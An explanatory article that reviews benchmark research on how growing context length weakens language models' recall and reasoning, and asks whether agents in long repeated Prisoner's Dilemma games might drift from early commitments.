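# How growing contexts change the behavior of language-model agents late in a run

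## Agents, growing contexts and repeated games

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses one action after another to complete a task. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool can be a web search, a command line or a form for entering a move in a game. A run is an agent's continuous activity from its first instruction until it stops. Some runs last for hours and take hundreds of steps.

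An agent's input gets longer with each step. If language models use long inputs less reliably than short ones, an agent late in a run might break a promise it made at the start, misremember what a partner did, or slide into a different strategy. An observer might then mistake the change for learning from experience. It is hard to measure how often this happens and how much of it is due to length, because long runs also differ from short ones in many other ways.

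### Tokens, the context and the agent loop

Language models process text in tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts the figure for Claude at about 3.5 characters, so the same transcript can take more tokens on one model than on another.

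A model's context is all the text it receives as input for one response, and its context window is the most it accepts. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the developer's instructions, every message, the tool descriptions and whatever the tools return all take up room in the window. So does the response, including any reasoning the model writes before it answers. The current Claude models accept a million tokens and older ones 200,000.

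Anthropic compares the context window to a working memory, distinct from what the model learned in training. Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned, so they are the same in round 1 of a game and round 500. Whatever an agent knows about this particular game has to come from its context. Unlike human memory, the context still contains the exact words of round 1 at round 500 unless a program has removed them, but the model's use of them may decline.

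Developers usually put standing instructions in a system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that this text can include the model's role, its task, and rules and guardrails. Many of an agent's commitments are in the system prompt. A commitment is a rule, promise or goal that the agent receives or adopts early and that should still govern its later actions. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains that system instructions normally come before every message. A rule in the system prompt therefore stays at the top as the context grows, with more and more text between it and the point where the model must decide.

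*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program first assembles an input from the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the program runs the command, adds the request and the output to the end of the input, and sends the whole input back to the model. This repeats until the model gives an answer. If the user replies, the program adds the reply to the end too.

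Codex leaves the earlier text unchanged so that the old input is an exact prefix of the new one and the server can reuse its computation for that part. When a setting such as the agent's permissions changes mid-run, Codex therefore adds a message about the new setting and leaves the outdated message in place. A long context can thus contain both outdated and current instructions.

### How long is "late"?

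How fast the context grows depends on how much text each step adds. Suppose an agent plays 500 rounds of a game, and every round adds 300 tokens for a message to the partner, a few sentences of reasoning, the partner's reply and the result. By the end, the history is 500 × 300 = 150,000 tokens long, or about 112,000 English words, and would fill three quarters of a 200,000-token window. If the program keeps only a 20-token record of each round, the final history is 500 × 20 = 10,000 tokens, a twentieth of the window. The longer history passes that length in round 34. Readers therefore can't work out the input length late in a run from the round number alone; they also need to know how the experimenter stored the history.

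Published experiments differ a good deal in how they present past rounds to the model. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gives models the whole history in a code as terse as "R1: J,J. R2: J,J.", where J is one of the two possible moves. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) records a round in a full sentence with both moves and both scores, but its prompt includes only a limited number of recent rounds (five in the printed example) along with running totals. If the number of past rounds an agent sees (its history length) is fixed, the input in round 90 is hardly longer than in round 10.

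*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) passes the earlier rounds to the model as chat messages. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) lists the most recent round first in its prompt and asks for a one-letter answer. The oldest round is therefore closest to the model's answer, whereas in an ordinary agent loop the most recent one is.

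Contexts also differ in how much reasoning text they retain. According to Anthropic, the interface keeps reasoning from earlier turns by default on recent Claude models and removes it on many older ones. Two agents could therefore make the same 500 moves and end with contexts of very different lengths.

### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Games are convenient for studying late changes in behavior because the right move often depends on earlier events, and the record shows exactly what those were. Studies often use the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives 5, 3, 1 and 0 as the common payoffs, and Affonso uses the same values with language models.

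| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 points each | agent 0, partner 5 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 5, partner 0 | 1 point each |

In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the partner does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both players defect, each gets 1 point, when cooperating would have given each 3. Repetition changes this because a player can respond to a defection in the next round. Over 500 rounds, steady cooperation earns each player 1,500 points and steady defection 500. A player who betrays a cooperative partner gains 2 extra points in that round. If the partner never cooperates again, the betrayer then gets at least 2 points less in every later round than continued cooperation would have earned. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than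 steady cooperation, since it averages only 2.5 points per round. However, if both players know which round is last, they know that nobody can punish a defection in it.

Tit-for-tat is the best-known strategy for the repeated game. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It won both computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod made famous in the early 1980s. Grim trigger is harsher. A player using it cooperates until the partner defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game.

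A tit-for-tat player needs the partner's latest move, which is always near the end of a growing transcript, while a grim-trigger player needs to know whether the partner has ever defected, and the evidence for that can be anywhere in the transcript. If the partner defected only once, in round 12 of 500, then by the last round that entry is about 146,000 tokens back in the wordy transcript and a little under 10,000 back in the terse one.

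An agent can also play grim trigger without searching the whole record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also writes the strategy as a rule about the previous round alone: cooperate if both players cooperated in it, and otherwise defect. An agent that follows this rule without error makes the same moves as one that searches the record, because after the first betrayal its own defection in each round leads it to defect in the next. The two methods can differ after a mistake. If the agent cooperates by mistake in round 300 and its partner also cooperates, the rule leads it back to cooperation, whereas an agent that searches the record would still find the betrayal in round 12 and defect. An agent can therefore seem to remember an old betrayal when it is only continuing its own recent pattern.

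Mistakes lower scores under either strategy. If one of two tit-for-tat players mistakes a cooperation for a defection and retaliates, the two can take turns defecting for many rounds. With any constant error rate, however small, their average score over a very long game approaches 2.25 points a round, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins. One mistaken defection between two grim-trigger players leads to a long string of mutual defections.

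### The claim, link by link

The worry about long runs is a chain of five claims, and each one can fail separately.

1. Models use their context less reliably as it gets longer. Anthropic offers a mechanism under the name "attention budget". In a transformer, the design behind these models, every token can attend to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs. Going from 10,000 tokens to 150,000 multiplies the pairs by 225. Training data also contains more short texts than long ones. Arithmetic of this kind does not show that any particular fact gets lost, and Anthropic's engineers themselves describe a gradual slope without a cliff. The link breaks if a model does as well at the lengths its runs actually reach as it does on short inputs.

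2. An agent's context grows during a run. This is true of the plain loop. It stops being true when the program shows only the last few rounds, deletes old tool outputs, or uses compaction, which replaces the accumulated context with a shorter summary. An agent may then drop a commitment because the text is gone, a different failure from overlooking text that is still there.

3. Keeping promises and reciprocating depend on using the context. How much they depend on it varies, as tit-for-tat and grim trigger show. The link breaks where the needed fact is always recent, or where the program repeats the rule every round. It also breaks where training has given the model a habit that it follows whatever the history contains. A model that always cooperates has nothing to forget.

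4. Behavior therefore shifts late in the run. Poorer use of the context could instead produce scattered errors with no direction, or errors too rare to alter the outcome. To establish a shift, an experimenter has to show that the agent acts differently late than it did early in a comparable situation, and that a change in the partner's conduct is not the reason.

5. The shift can look like learning. In-context learning is a change in behavior that uses information in the context, without any change to the model's weights. An agent that finds out by round 300 that its partner never retaliates, and starts to defect, has learned in this sense. An agent that has lost track of its promise might also start to defect in round 300, with exactly the same moves from then on. The resemblance stops mattering if other evidence separates the two cases, for instance if the defections disappear once an experimenter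 removes the rounds that revealed the partner's weakness.

### Length effects and content effects

A length effect is a change in output caused by the amount of input when the relevant content stays the same, while a content effect is a change caused by what the input says when its length stays the same.

Suppose an agent is told to cooperate unless its partner has defected, and an experimenter stops the game after round 200. The partner has cooperated in every round, and at 20 tokens a round the history is 4,000 tokens long. The experimenter copies the history and inserts 56,000 tokens of old weather reports, making it as long as a 200-round history at 300 tokens a round. If the agent reliably cooperates on the original and defects on the padded copy, length is responsible, because nothing about the partner has changed. The experimenter then makes another copy of the original and changes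 the partner's last ten moves to defections, keeping the length the same. If the agent defects on this copy, it is responding to the content and following its instructions.

In an ordinary run, every round adds both tokens and information about the partner, so comparing round 10 with round 400 cannot separate their effects. The weather reports serve as a padding control, a test condition that adds neutral text so that context length can vary without new information about the partner.

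Length and content can also act in sequence. Suppose the length of the context alone leads the agent to overlook its instruction once and defect in round 250. That defection and the partner's response become part of the record, and the agent may keep defecting because of them. An experimenter who shortened the input at round 400 without altering the moves might then see no recovery, even though length caused the first defection.

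## Finding a fact in a long input

Most tests of the first link in the chain, that models use their context less reliably as it grows, measure recall, the ability to give back a piece of information from the context when a question calls for it. An experimenter puts a known fact into inputs of different lengths, asks about it many times, and calculates the share of correct answers at each length. Researchers can grade some answers by checking whether the output contains the right string. For free-form answers, they often have a second model judge whether the output agrees with the reference answer.

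The score depends heavily on what else is in the input. A phone number, for example, is easier to find in a novel than in a phone book.

### One needle, then many documents

Gregory Kamradt introduced the needle test in 2023. It hides one fact, the needle, in long filler text and asks the model for it. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes Kamradt's needle as a sentence about San Francisco and his filler as essays by the programmer Paul Graham. An experimenter varies the amount of filler and the depth of the needle to get a score for each combination of length and position. The test is inexpensive to run and works at any length. It is also easy for models, because the needle shares words with the question and little in the essays resembles it.

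In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested models on more crowded inputs. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and supplied 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages with each, none longer than 100 tokens. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were distractors, text that resembles the wanted fact but does not answer the question. A search program selected the most relevant passages that lacked the answer. The researchers then varied the position of the passage with the answer. Even the 30-passage inputs averaged only about 4,400 tokens on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time.

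| Place of the right passage among 20 | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5-Turbo** | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| **Claude-1.3** | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy was high when the passage containing the answer came at the start of the input, low when it was in the middle, and somewhat better when it came at the end. With no passages, the model answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from what it had learned in training, slightly more than when it was given twenty passages with the answer in the tenth. With only the passage containing the answer, it reached 88.3%.

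The effect of a longer input also depended on the answer's position. For the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window, going from 10 to 30 passages lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 73.4% when the answer came first and left it at about 63% when the answer came last. The lowest accuracy at any tested position fell from 61.0% to 50.5%. Each added passage was also a distractor, so these figures don't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

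A second task used almost no natural language. The input was a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random 128-bit identifiers, and the model had to return the identifier paired with a given one. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length, but the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token context window fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position in the 300-pair list, which was about 15,000 tokens long. When Liu and colleagues put the request before the list as well as after it, every model became nearly perfect. Models of this type process each token using only the tokens before it, so a request that comes last cannot affect how they process the list. An agent whose system prompt tells it to watch for defections may have the same advantage over one asked about them only at the end. Repeating the request barely helped with the Wikipedia passages, however.

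### Harder needles

These models are now outdated, as are most of the models in later tests. Those tests still show what the needle test leaves out.

The RULER benchmark has 13 tasks, including searches for several needles, chains of variable assignments and word counts. Hsieh and colleagues ran 17 models on inputs from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They defined a model's effective length as the longest input at which it still scored above 85.6%, the score of the older Llama2-7B at 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 accepted 128,000 tokens but had an effective length of 64,000. All 17 models had advertised context lengths of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half passed at that length. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only one to pass at 128,000.

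In the most crowded version of the needle task, the filler consists entirely of other needles, each giving a "magic number" for a different word. Yi-34B, which was almost perfect on the plain needle test, lost about 40 points on this version at 256,000 tokens. That length exceeds the 200,000 tokens the model supports, which may account for part of the loss. When it was wrong, it often returned a number that appeared near the correct one in the input. On a word-counting task at 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of its outputs copied the worked example from the start of the prompt, which it never did on short inputs.

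*NOLIMA* (2025) removes the words that the question and the needle share. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is the statement that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, the model must connect the museum with the city. A wrong answer could therefore mean that the model does not know where the museum is, rather than that it failed to find the needle. But that gap in knowledge would exist at every input length, so it cannot by itself explain a decline in accuracy as the input grows.

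Small models still decline steeply on NoLiMa. In November 2026, *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* reported that Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a more ordinary question-answering task, Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range. The paper's proposed fix, a change to how the model encodes position, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa scores to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000, still a loss of about half.

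Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *HELMET*, asked whether recall tests predict performance on realistic work. They compared 59 models on seven kinds of task and found most of them perfect on the needle test. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 100% at every length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but its score for ranking passages by relevance fell from 67.0 to 14.0 over that range. Ranking requires comparison as well as recall, and *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports a decline even where recall is perfect. Needle tests with distracting needles separate the models much better than the original test, on which most scored close to 100% or close to zero.

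### Chroma's study of context rot

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. The three researchers work at Chroma, and "context rot" is the company's name for performance becoming less reliable as input gets longer. Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model can work from a short input, so the company benefits commercially if long inputs work badly. It published its code so that others can repeat the tests.

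In the main experiments, the researchers kept the question and the needle fixed and varied the filler. They ran every model at 8 lengths and 11 needle positions for each combination of needle, filler topic and filler order. GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

Hong and colleagues first tested how the similarity between needle and question affects accuracy. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and comparing two lists gives a score for how close the texts are in meaning. They averaged this score over five embedding models. They wrote eight needles for a question about writing advice, with scores from 0.445 to 0.775, and eight more for a question about search software. Accuracy fell faster with length when the needle was less similar to the question. The better language models handled even the dissimilar needles well on short inputs, so the needles were not too hard in themselves,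 which is good evidence that length affects accuracy.

The next test added distractors, statements that resembled the needle but did not answer the question. The question asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the needle said to write every week. One distractor gave a professor's advice, another gave the classmate's worst advice, and a third gave a tip the narrator no longer believed in. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the loss grew as the input got longer. The Claude models often said they could find no answer, whereas the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. This difference could matter a good deal in an agent, because one that reports a gap in its record can look again, while one that is sure of a betrayal that never happened may retaliate.

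The filler text affected how well models found the needle. All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the filler's sentences than when they left the essays intact, and Chroma has no explanation for this. When the filler was Paul Graham's essays, models found an off-topic needle more easily than one that blended in, but when it was research papers, the needle's topic made almost no difference. A padding control is therefore not fully neutral, since 50,000 tokens of coherent prose can give different results from 50,000 tokens of scrambled prose.

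Chroma also used LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. The team kept 306 questions and gave each model either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did clearly better on the short version. Models did better on both versions when they could reason before answering, but a gap remained. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 said the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did. This test is closer to an agent's situation than the needle tests, but it is weaker evidence about length alone because the full histories also contain distractors.

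The last task was to copy a text of 25 to 10,000 words that repeats one word except in a single place (for example, "apples" among many copies of "apple"). The score measured how many edits would turn the output into the original. Every model got worse as the text grew. Some repeated the common word until they hit their output limit, and others wrote words that were not in the text. Longer texts also required longer outputs, which gave the models more chances to make a mistake.

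### Is the middle still a weak spot?

The U-shaped curve in *Lost in the Middle* was never universal, so it is compatible with Chroma's finding that position had no notable effect on its needle task. In 2023, Claude-1.3 varied by only about 4 points across positions, while GPT-3.5-Turbo varied by 22, and Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every position in the list of identifiers. Chroma also tested models two years newer, on a task with one needle and, in the baseline condition, no text resembling it.

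The missing distractors cannot be the whole explanation, because when Liu and colleagues replaced related passages with random Wikipedia ones, accuracy rose but the models still had trouble using the whole input. Better models are probably a large part of the explanation, though neither team ran the other's test on its own models. Position also mattered in Chroma's copying task, where models placed the odd word most accurately when it came early.

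An agent may show the U-shaped curve, but this needs to be tested in each model. If it does, the model is more likely to miss information from the middle rounds than the standing instructions at the top of the context or the partner's latest move at the bottom.

### A few distractors do most of the damage

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *THE FIRST DROP OF INK*, measured how accuracy changes with the share of distractors when total length is fixed. Each input contained one passage with the answer. The rest was weaker filler and "hard" distractors, which were Wikipedia passages on the question's topic that did not answer it. In the condition below, the filler repeated a few short sentences about grass, sky and sun. The scores are for Llama-3.1-8B on 200 questions per cell.

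| Share of hard distractors | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0% | 88.0% | 87.0% |
| 1% | 89.0% | 86.5% | 85.5% |
| 5% | 90.0% | 85.0% | 76.0% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 80.0% | 72.5% |
| 40% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 66.0% |
| 100% | 82.5% | 73.5% | 62.0% |

At 128,000 tokens, accuracy falls 25 points from the top row to the bottom, and the first tenth accounts for 14.5 of those points. In the top row, where the filler is plainly irrelevant, making the input 32 times as long lowers this model's accuracy by only 2 points.

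Gao and colleagues explain the shape of the curve with the arithmetic of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the tokens in its context. The weights add up to 1, so passages compete for them. If *p* is the share of hard distractors, the weight on the right passage is

1 / (1 + (1 − *p*)·*a* + *p*·*b* + *c*)

where *a* is the total pull of the distractors if all of them are weak, *b* is their total pull if all are hard, and *c* is the pull of everything else, such as the instructions. In the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that do most of the looking-up, one hard token pulled about 340 times as strongly as a weak one. Set *a* to 1 unit and *b* to 340. At *p* = 10%, the hard distractors contribute 34 units and the weak ones 0.9, so a tenth of the text already accounts for 97% of the competition. In a long context, where the distractors outweigh the other terms, the weight on the right passage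 is by then about 35 times smaller than at the start. The remaining nine tenths of the replacement reduce it only by another factor of 10. Accuracy falls far less than these weights do, so the formula accounts for the shape of the decline better than for its size.

The tables can also be used to roughly separate the effect of length from that of content. At 100 to 150 tokens per passage, a 4,000-token input full of hard distractors contains about 30 of them, and so does a 128,000-token input in which they make up 3% and the rest is meaningless filler. The filler did much more harm to one small model than to another. Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.5% on the short input and 78.0% on the long one, a gap that could be chance with 200 questions, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 74.0% to 51.5%.

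Shortening the input helped as well. The researchers started with 131,000 tokens, 20% hard distractors and the rest random passages, and removed only random passages. In a parallel test, they started with 80% hard distractors and removed those instead. Accuracy rose about as much in both tests as the input shrank to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard distractors had a clear advantage only once almost none were left. All of these results come from small and mid-size open models, and leading models may cope better.

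### Scores in 2026

The usual hard test for leading models is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The input is a long synthetic conversation in which a user makes several near-identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the fifth of eight poems on the same subject. The model therefore has to both find the poems and keep track of their order.

Models now score close to the maximum on the easier versions. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* lists GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 95.2% with two matching requests in 128,000 tokens. Finding a single needle is no longer much of a test, even in a million tokens. At that length, CodingFleet, a website that compiles benchmark results, lists GPT-5.5 at 96% and Gemini 3 at 99%.

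Models' scores vary widely when the input contains eight matching requests and runs up to a million tokens. The March 2026 essay *Long Context Benchmarks* reports 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and a million. For that same range, CodingFleet reports 74.0% for GPT-5.5, double its predecessor's score, and 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7.

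Newer models do not always score higher. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Opus 4.6, though Epoch AI dates Opus 4.6 to February 2026 and Opus 4.7 to April. CodingFleet attributes the drop to a deliberate trade-off in favor of honesty. If Opus 4.7 declines to answer more often when it is unsure, some of the lost points reflect less guessing rather than poorer recall, much as with the Claude models in Chroma's tests.

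Small differences between such scores mean little. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) found that developers had used different versions of the needle test and of MRCR for different models, and that Google had used an internal version of MRCR for Gemini 2.0. A gap of 40 points is harder to explain by differences in test versions. The scores are also for models from early and mid-2026 (Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June), and the best models at the end of the year may well do better.

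### Why an agent's log is a phone book

An agent's record of a repeated game is much more like MRCR than Kamradt's test. The entries for rounds 211 and 212 may differ by a single digit, and every entry is a distractor for all the others. The share of what Gao and colleagues call hard distractors is high after a few rounds. If their curve also holds for game logs, performance drops most steeply early in the run, and later rounds mostly add length.

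How hard the log is to use depends on the question. "What did the partner do in round 12?" specifies the round, so the model can look up the entry, as in the list of identifiers that Claude-1.3 already handled in 2023. "Has the partner ever defected?", the question behind grim trigger, gives no round, so the model must notice one odd move among 499 ordinary ones, which is closer to finding "apples" in a page of "apple". "How did the partner react the second time I broke my word?" is an MRCR question, since several events fit the description and can be distinguished only by their order. A model that makes Yi-34B's mistake will report a real event from a neighboring round, which is harder to catch than an invented one.

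The level of concern should still depend on length. The terse 500-round log is 10,000 tokens long, and leading models have difficulty with eight-needle MRCR at 50 to 100 times that length. An agent that keeps every message and all its reasoning gets much closer to that range.

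## Reasoning with facts the model can still recite

An agent can find the right entry in its log and still make the wrong move. Suppose it has promised to play grim trigger, which means defecting in every round after its partner first defects, and its partner defected in round 12. To keep the promise, the agent has to find that entry, connect it with the rule and conclude that it must defect now. Recall tests cover only the first step. If the other two become less reliable as the context grows, the agent could still cooperate even though it can quote the round 12 entry word for word.

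### Longer inputs with the facts in plain view

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (October 2025), Yufeng Du, Minyang Tian and colleagues tried to separate recalling a fact from using it. They took short problems that most models handle well and split each into a question and the evidence needed to answer it. They put the evidence first in the input, then filler, then the question. This makes the evidence easy to recall, since it stays in one piece at the start, where models tend to overlook the least.

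The experiments used four tasks. One lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three of them. The other three come from well-known test sets of math word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programming exercises (HumanEval). For the math problems, the evidence also included worked reasoning steps.

To check recall, the researchers asked the model in a separate prompt to copy out the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, as many as it did without filler. But its accuracy on these problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

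At 30,000 tokens, Mistral-7B's share of exact copies on the multiple-choice problems fell by 29 points, and this weaker recall could account for its 20-point loss in accuracy. But at 15,000 tokens, its accuracy had already fallen by 17 points even though it copied as well as ever. Copying and solving also took place in separate prompts, so a model that could copy the evidence on request may still not have consulted it properly when solving the problem.

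The essays might have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. In one example, the evidence is that x1 = 100 and x2 = x1, and the question is what x3 equals if x3 = x2 + 46. The model answered 146 on the short version. With 25,000 spaces in between, it wrote that x2 equals 100, but a few lines later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not solve the problem.

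The researchers then masked the filler, so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short version. The two were still up to 30,000 positions apart. In another variant, they put the spaces before everything else, so the evidence was right next to the question. The table gives accuracy without filler and the points lost with 30,000 tokens of it.

| | No filler | Essays between | Spaces between | Masked filler between | Spaces in front |
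|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama, sums** | 96% | −85 | −48 | −50 | −20 |
| **Llama, math** | 88% | −12 | −7 | −20 | −7 |
| **Llama, multiple choice** | 63% | −24 | −20 | −21 | −19 |
| **Llama, code** | 57% | −48 | −32 | −50 | −18 |
| **Mistral, sums** | 68% | −66 | −28 | −34 | −17 |
| **Mistral, math** | 71% | −34 | −30 | −15 | −8 |
| **Mistral, multiple choice** | 54% | −20 | −14 | −12 | −10 |
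| **Mistral, code** | 35% | −35 | −11 | −8 | −10 |

Both models lost accuracy on every task in every variant. The sizes of these losses are less certain because the researchers ran each experiment only once. Mistral's math score without filler varied from 64% to 71% between experiments, and Llama's loss on sums with masked filler was 70 points at 26,250 tokens but 50 at 30,000. Differences of a few points between columns therefore mean little.

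### Larger models lose less

The researchers also tested three commercial models, using only spaces between the evidence and the question. The losses were mostly small.

| Change with 30,000 spaces | Sums | Math | Multiple choice | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0 | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| **Gemini 2.0** | 0 | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |
| **Claude** | −4.8 | −6.0 | −67.6 | −4.8 |

The obvious exception is Claude's multiple-choice accuracy, which fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so poorer reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The prompt told the model to answer only with an option number, and Claude may often have responded with something else, such as a remark about the blank input. The commercial models did sometimes refuse to recite evidence from long inputs, which is why the researchers left them out of the recall check.

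There are other reasons to be cautious about the Claude results. The paper calls the model Claude 3.5 in its table but Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its text. The figures for sums and code are also identical at every length, including a starting score of 90.2%. That is a possible score on the 164 programming exercises, but all the other scores on sums are whole numbers, so the row for sums was probably copied from the row for code by mistake.

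All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures are out of date. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested newer models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It placed a long stretch of Shakespeare's plays before each of 400 olympiad-level math problems and left the problems themselves intact. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and by 9.8 for gpt-oss-120b, with Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2 Thinking in between. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 89.6%, while gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

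All five models also wrote less reasoning, from 14% less for Gemini to 51% less for gpt-oss on the math problems. Most of the missing text was checking. In an analysis of Qwen3-32B, the reasoning up to the first candidate answer was 12% shorter with Shakespeare in the context, and the part after it was 36% shorter.

To test whether the filler itself was responsible, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished chains of reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 in different contexts. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases without filler and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of filler. With filler, it also used words such as "wait" and "maybe" less often and rated its confidence higher for the same partial reasoning. For chains it had written with Shakespeare in the context, it gave the top confidence score 41% of the time without filler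 and 85% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it.

This is strong evidence that irrelevant text has an effect, since the problem and the reasoning so far were the same in both conditions. If the effect carries over to agents, an agent late in a run could settle on a move sooner and be less likely to check it against an earlier promise. When the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to Gemma's reasoning, accuracy rose from 67.0% to only 68.3% with the filler still in place, and to 71.8% with the filler removed.

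### Length and difficulty grow together

In ordinary work, a longer context usually comes with a harder problem, and studies that ignore this overestimate the effect of length. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) varies the number of steps in a logical proof, or its depth. In the original test, a regression attributed nearly all the failures to context length (coefficient −1.48) and almost none to proof depth (−0.15, not significant). The study then used shared contexts so that length no longer varied with depth, and the two had similar effects (−0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth).

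Accuracy fell even on depth-zero questions in the shared contexts, from 99.1% with a median of 133 tokens to 85.5% with a median of 2,604. This drop may not be due to length alone, because material in a shared context can also distract a model.

Coding agents show a similar pattern. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), nine models had to make repairs that depended on one another. Contexts stopped growing much once a task needed about four levels of repair, but success kept falling as more levels were added. Among runs of similar context length, success also fell as the number of levels rose. An agent may therefore fail late in a run because it has reached a harder part of the task, rather than because its context is long.

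### Recite first, then reason

Du, Tian and colleagues propose a remedy that uses two prompts. The model first copies the relevant evidence out of the long input, then answers from a new prompt that contains only that copy and the question. On the math problems, Mistral-7B scored 70.6% without filler and 35.5% with about 26,000 tokens of essays added. The two-prompt method raised its score at that length to 66.7%.

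GPT-4o gained much less, at most 4 points on two question-answering tasks from the RULER benchmark (from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens). It gained about 2 points even at 4,000 tokens, where length should hardly matter. The second prompt leaves out distractors as well as filler, so some of the gain comes from removing distractors rather than from shortening the context.

A later study, *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), supports the basic idea but finds a limit to it. The study compares how much models benefit from evidence inside a full context and from the same evidence in compact form. With the compact version, two Qwen models recovered nearly all of the benefit they had lost in the full context. Gemma3-12B did not, so it also had some trouble using evidence in a short input.

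The method needs the fresh prompt. Models copy from their input while they reason, and they copy more as the input grows. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured the share of three-token sequences in the reasoning that came straight from the prompt. As math problems grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, that share rose from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus and from 20.0% to 29.7% for a Claude model. This copying makes the context even longer, and it doesn't select anything when the model copies most of its input.

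For an agent in a repeated game, the program could first ask for the promise and the rounds that bear on it, then request a move based on that extract alone. The first step is the weak point, because if the agent leaves out round 12, it can't recover that round from the second prompt. The researchers mention this problem with the small open models, which failed at retrieval on RULER and so did worse with this method than when simply asked the question.

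### Attention dilution

The simplest explanation for why seemingly harmless filler does damage comes from how attention weights are calculated. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which performs its own lookup. For every token the model processes, a head gives each available token a score *s*. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by dividing each *e*^*s* by the sum of *e*^*s* over all available tokens.

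Suppose that one relevant token scores *d* higher than each of *n* others. Its weight is

*e*^*d* / (*e*^*d* + *n*)

With *d* = 8, *e*^*d* is about 2,981. Among 1,000 other tokens, the relevant one gets 2,981 / 3,981, or about 0.75 of the weight. Among 100,000, it gets 2,981 / 102,981, or about 0.03. This is attention dilution. To hold the weight at some value *w*, the advantage has to be

*d* = ln *n* + ln(*w* / (1 − *w*))

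so it must grow with the logarithm of the length. Keeping the weight at 0.75 among 100,000 tokens takes an advantage of 12.6. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, count this among the reasons why models use less of their context than its nominal size suggests.

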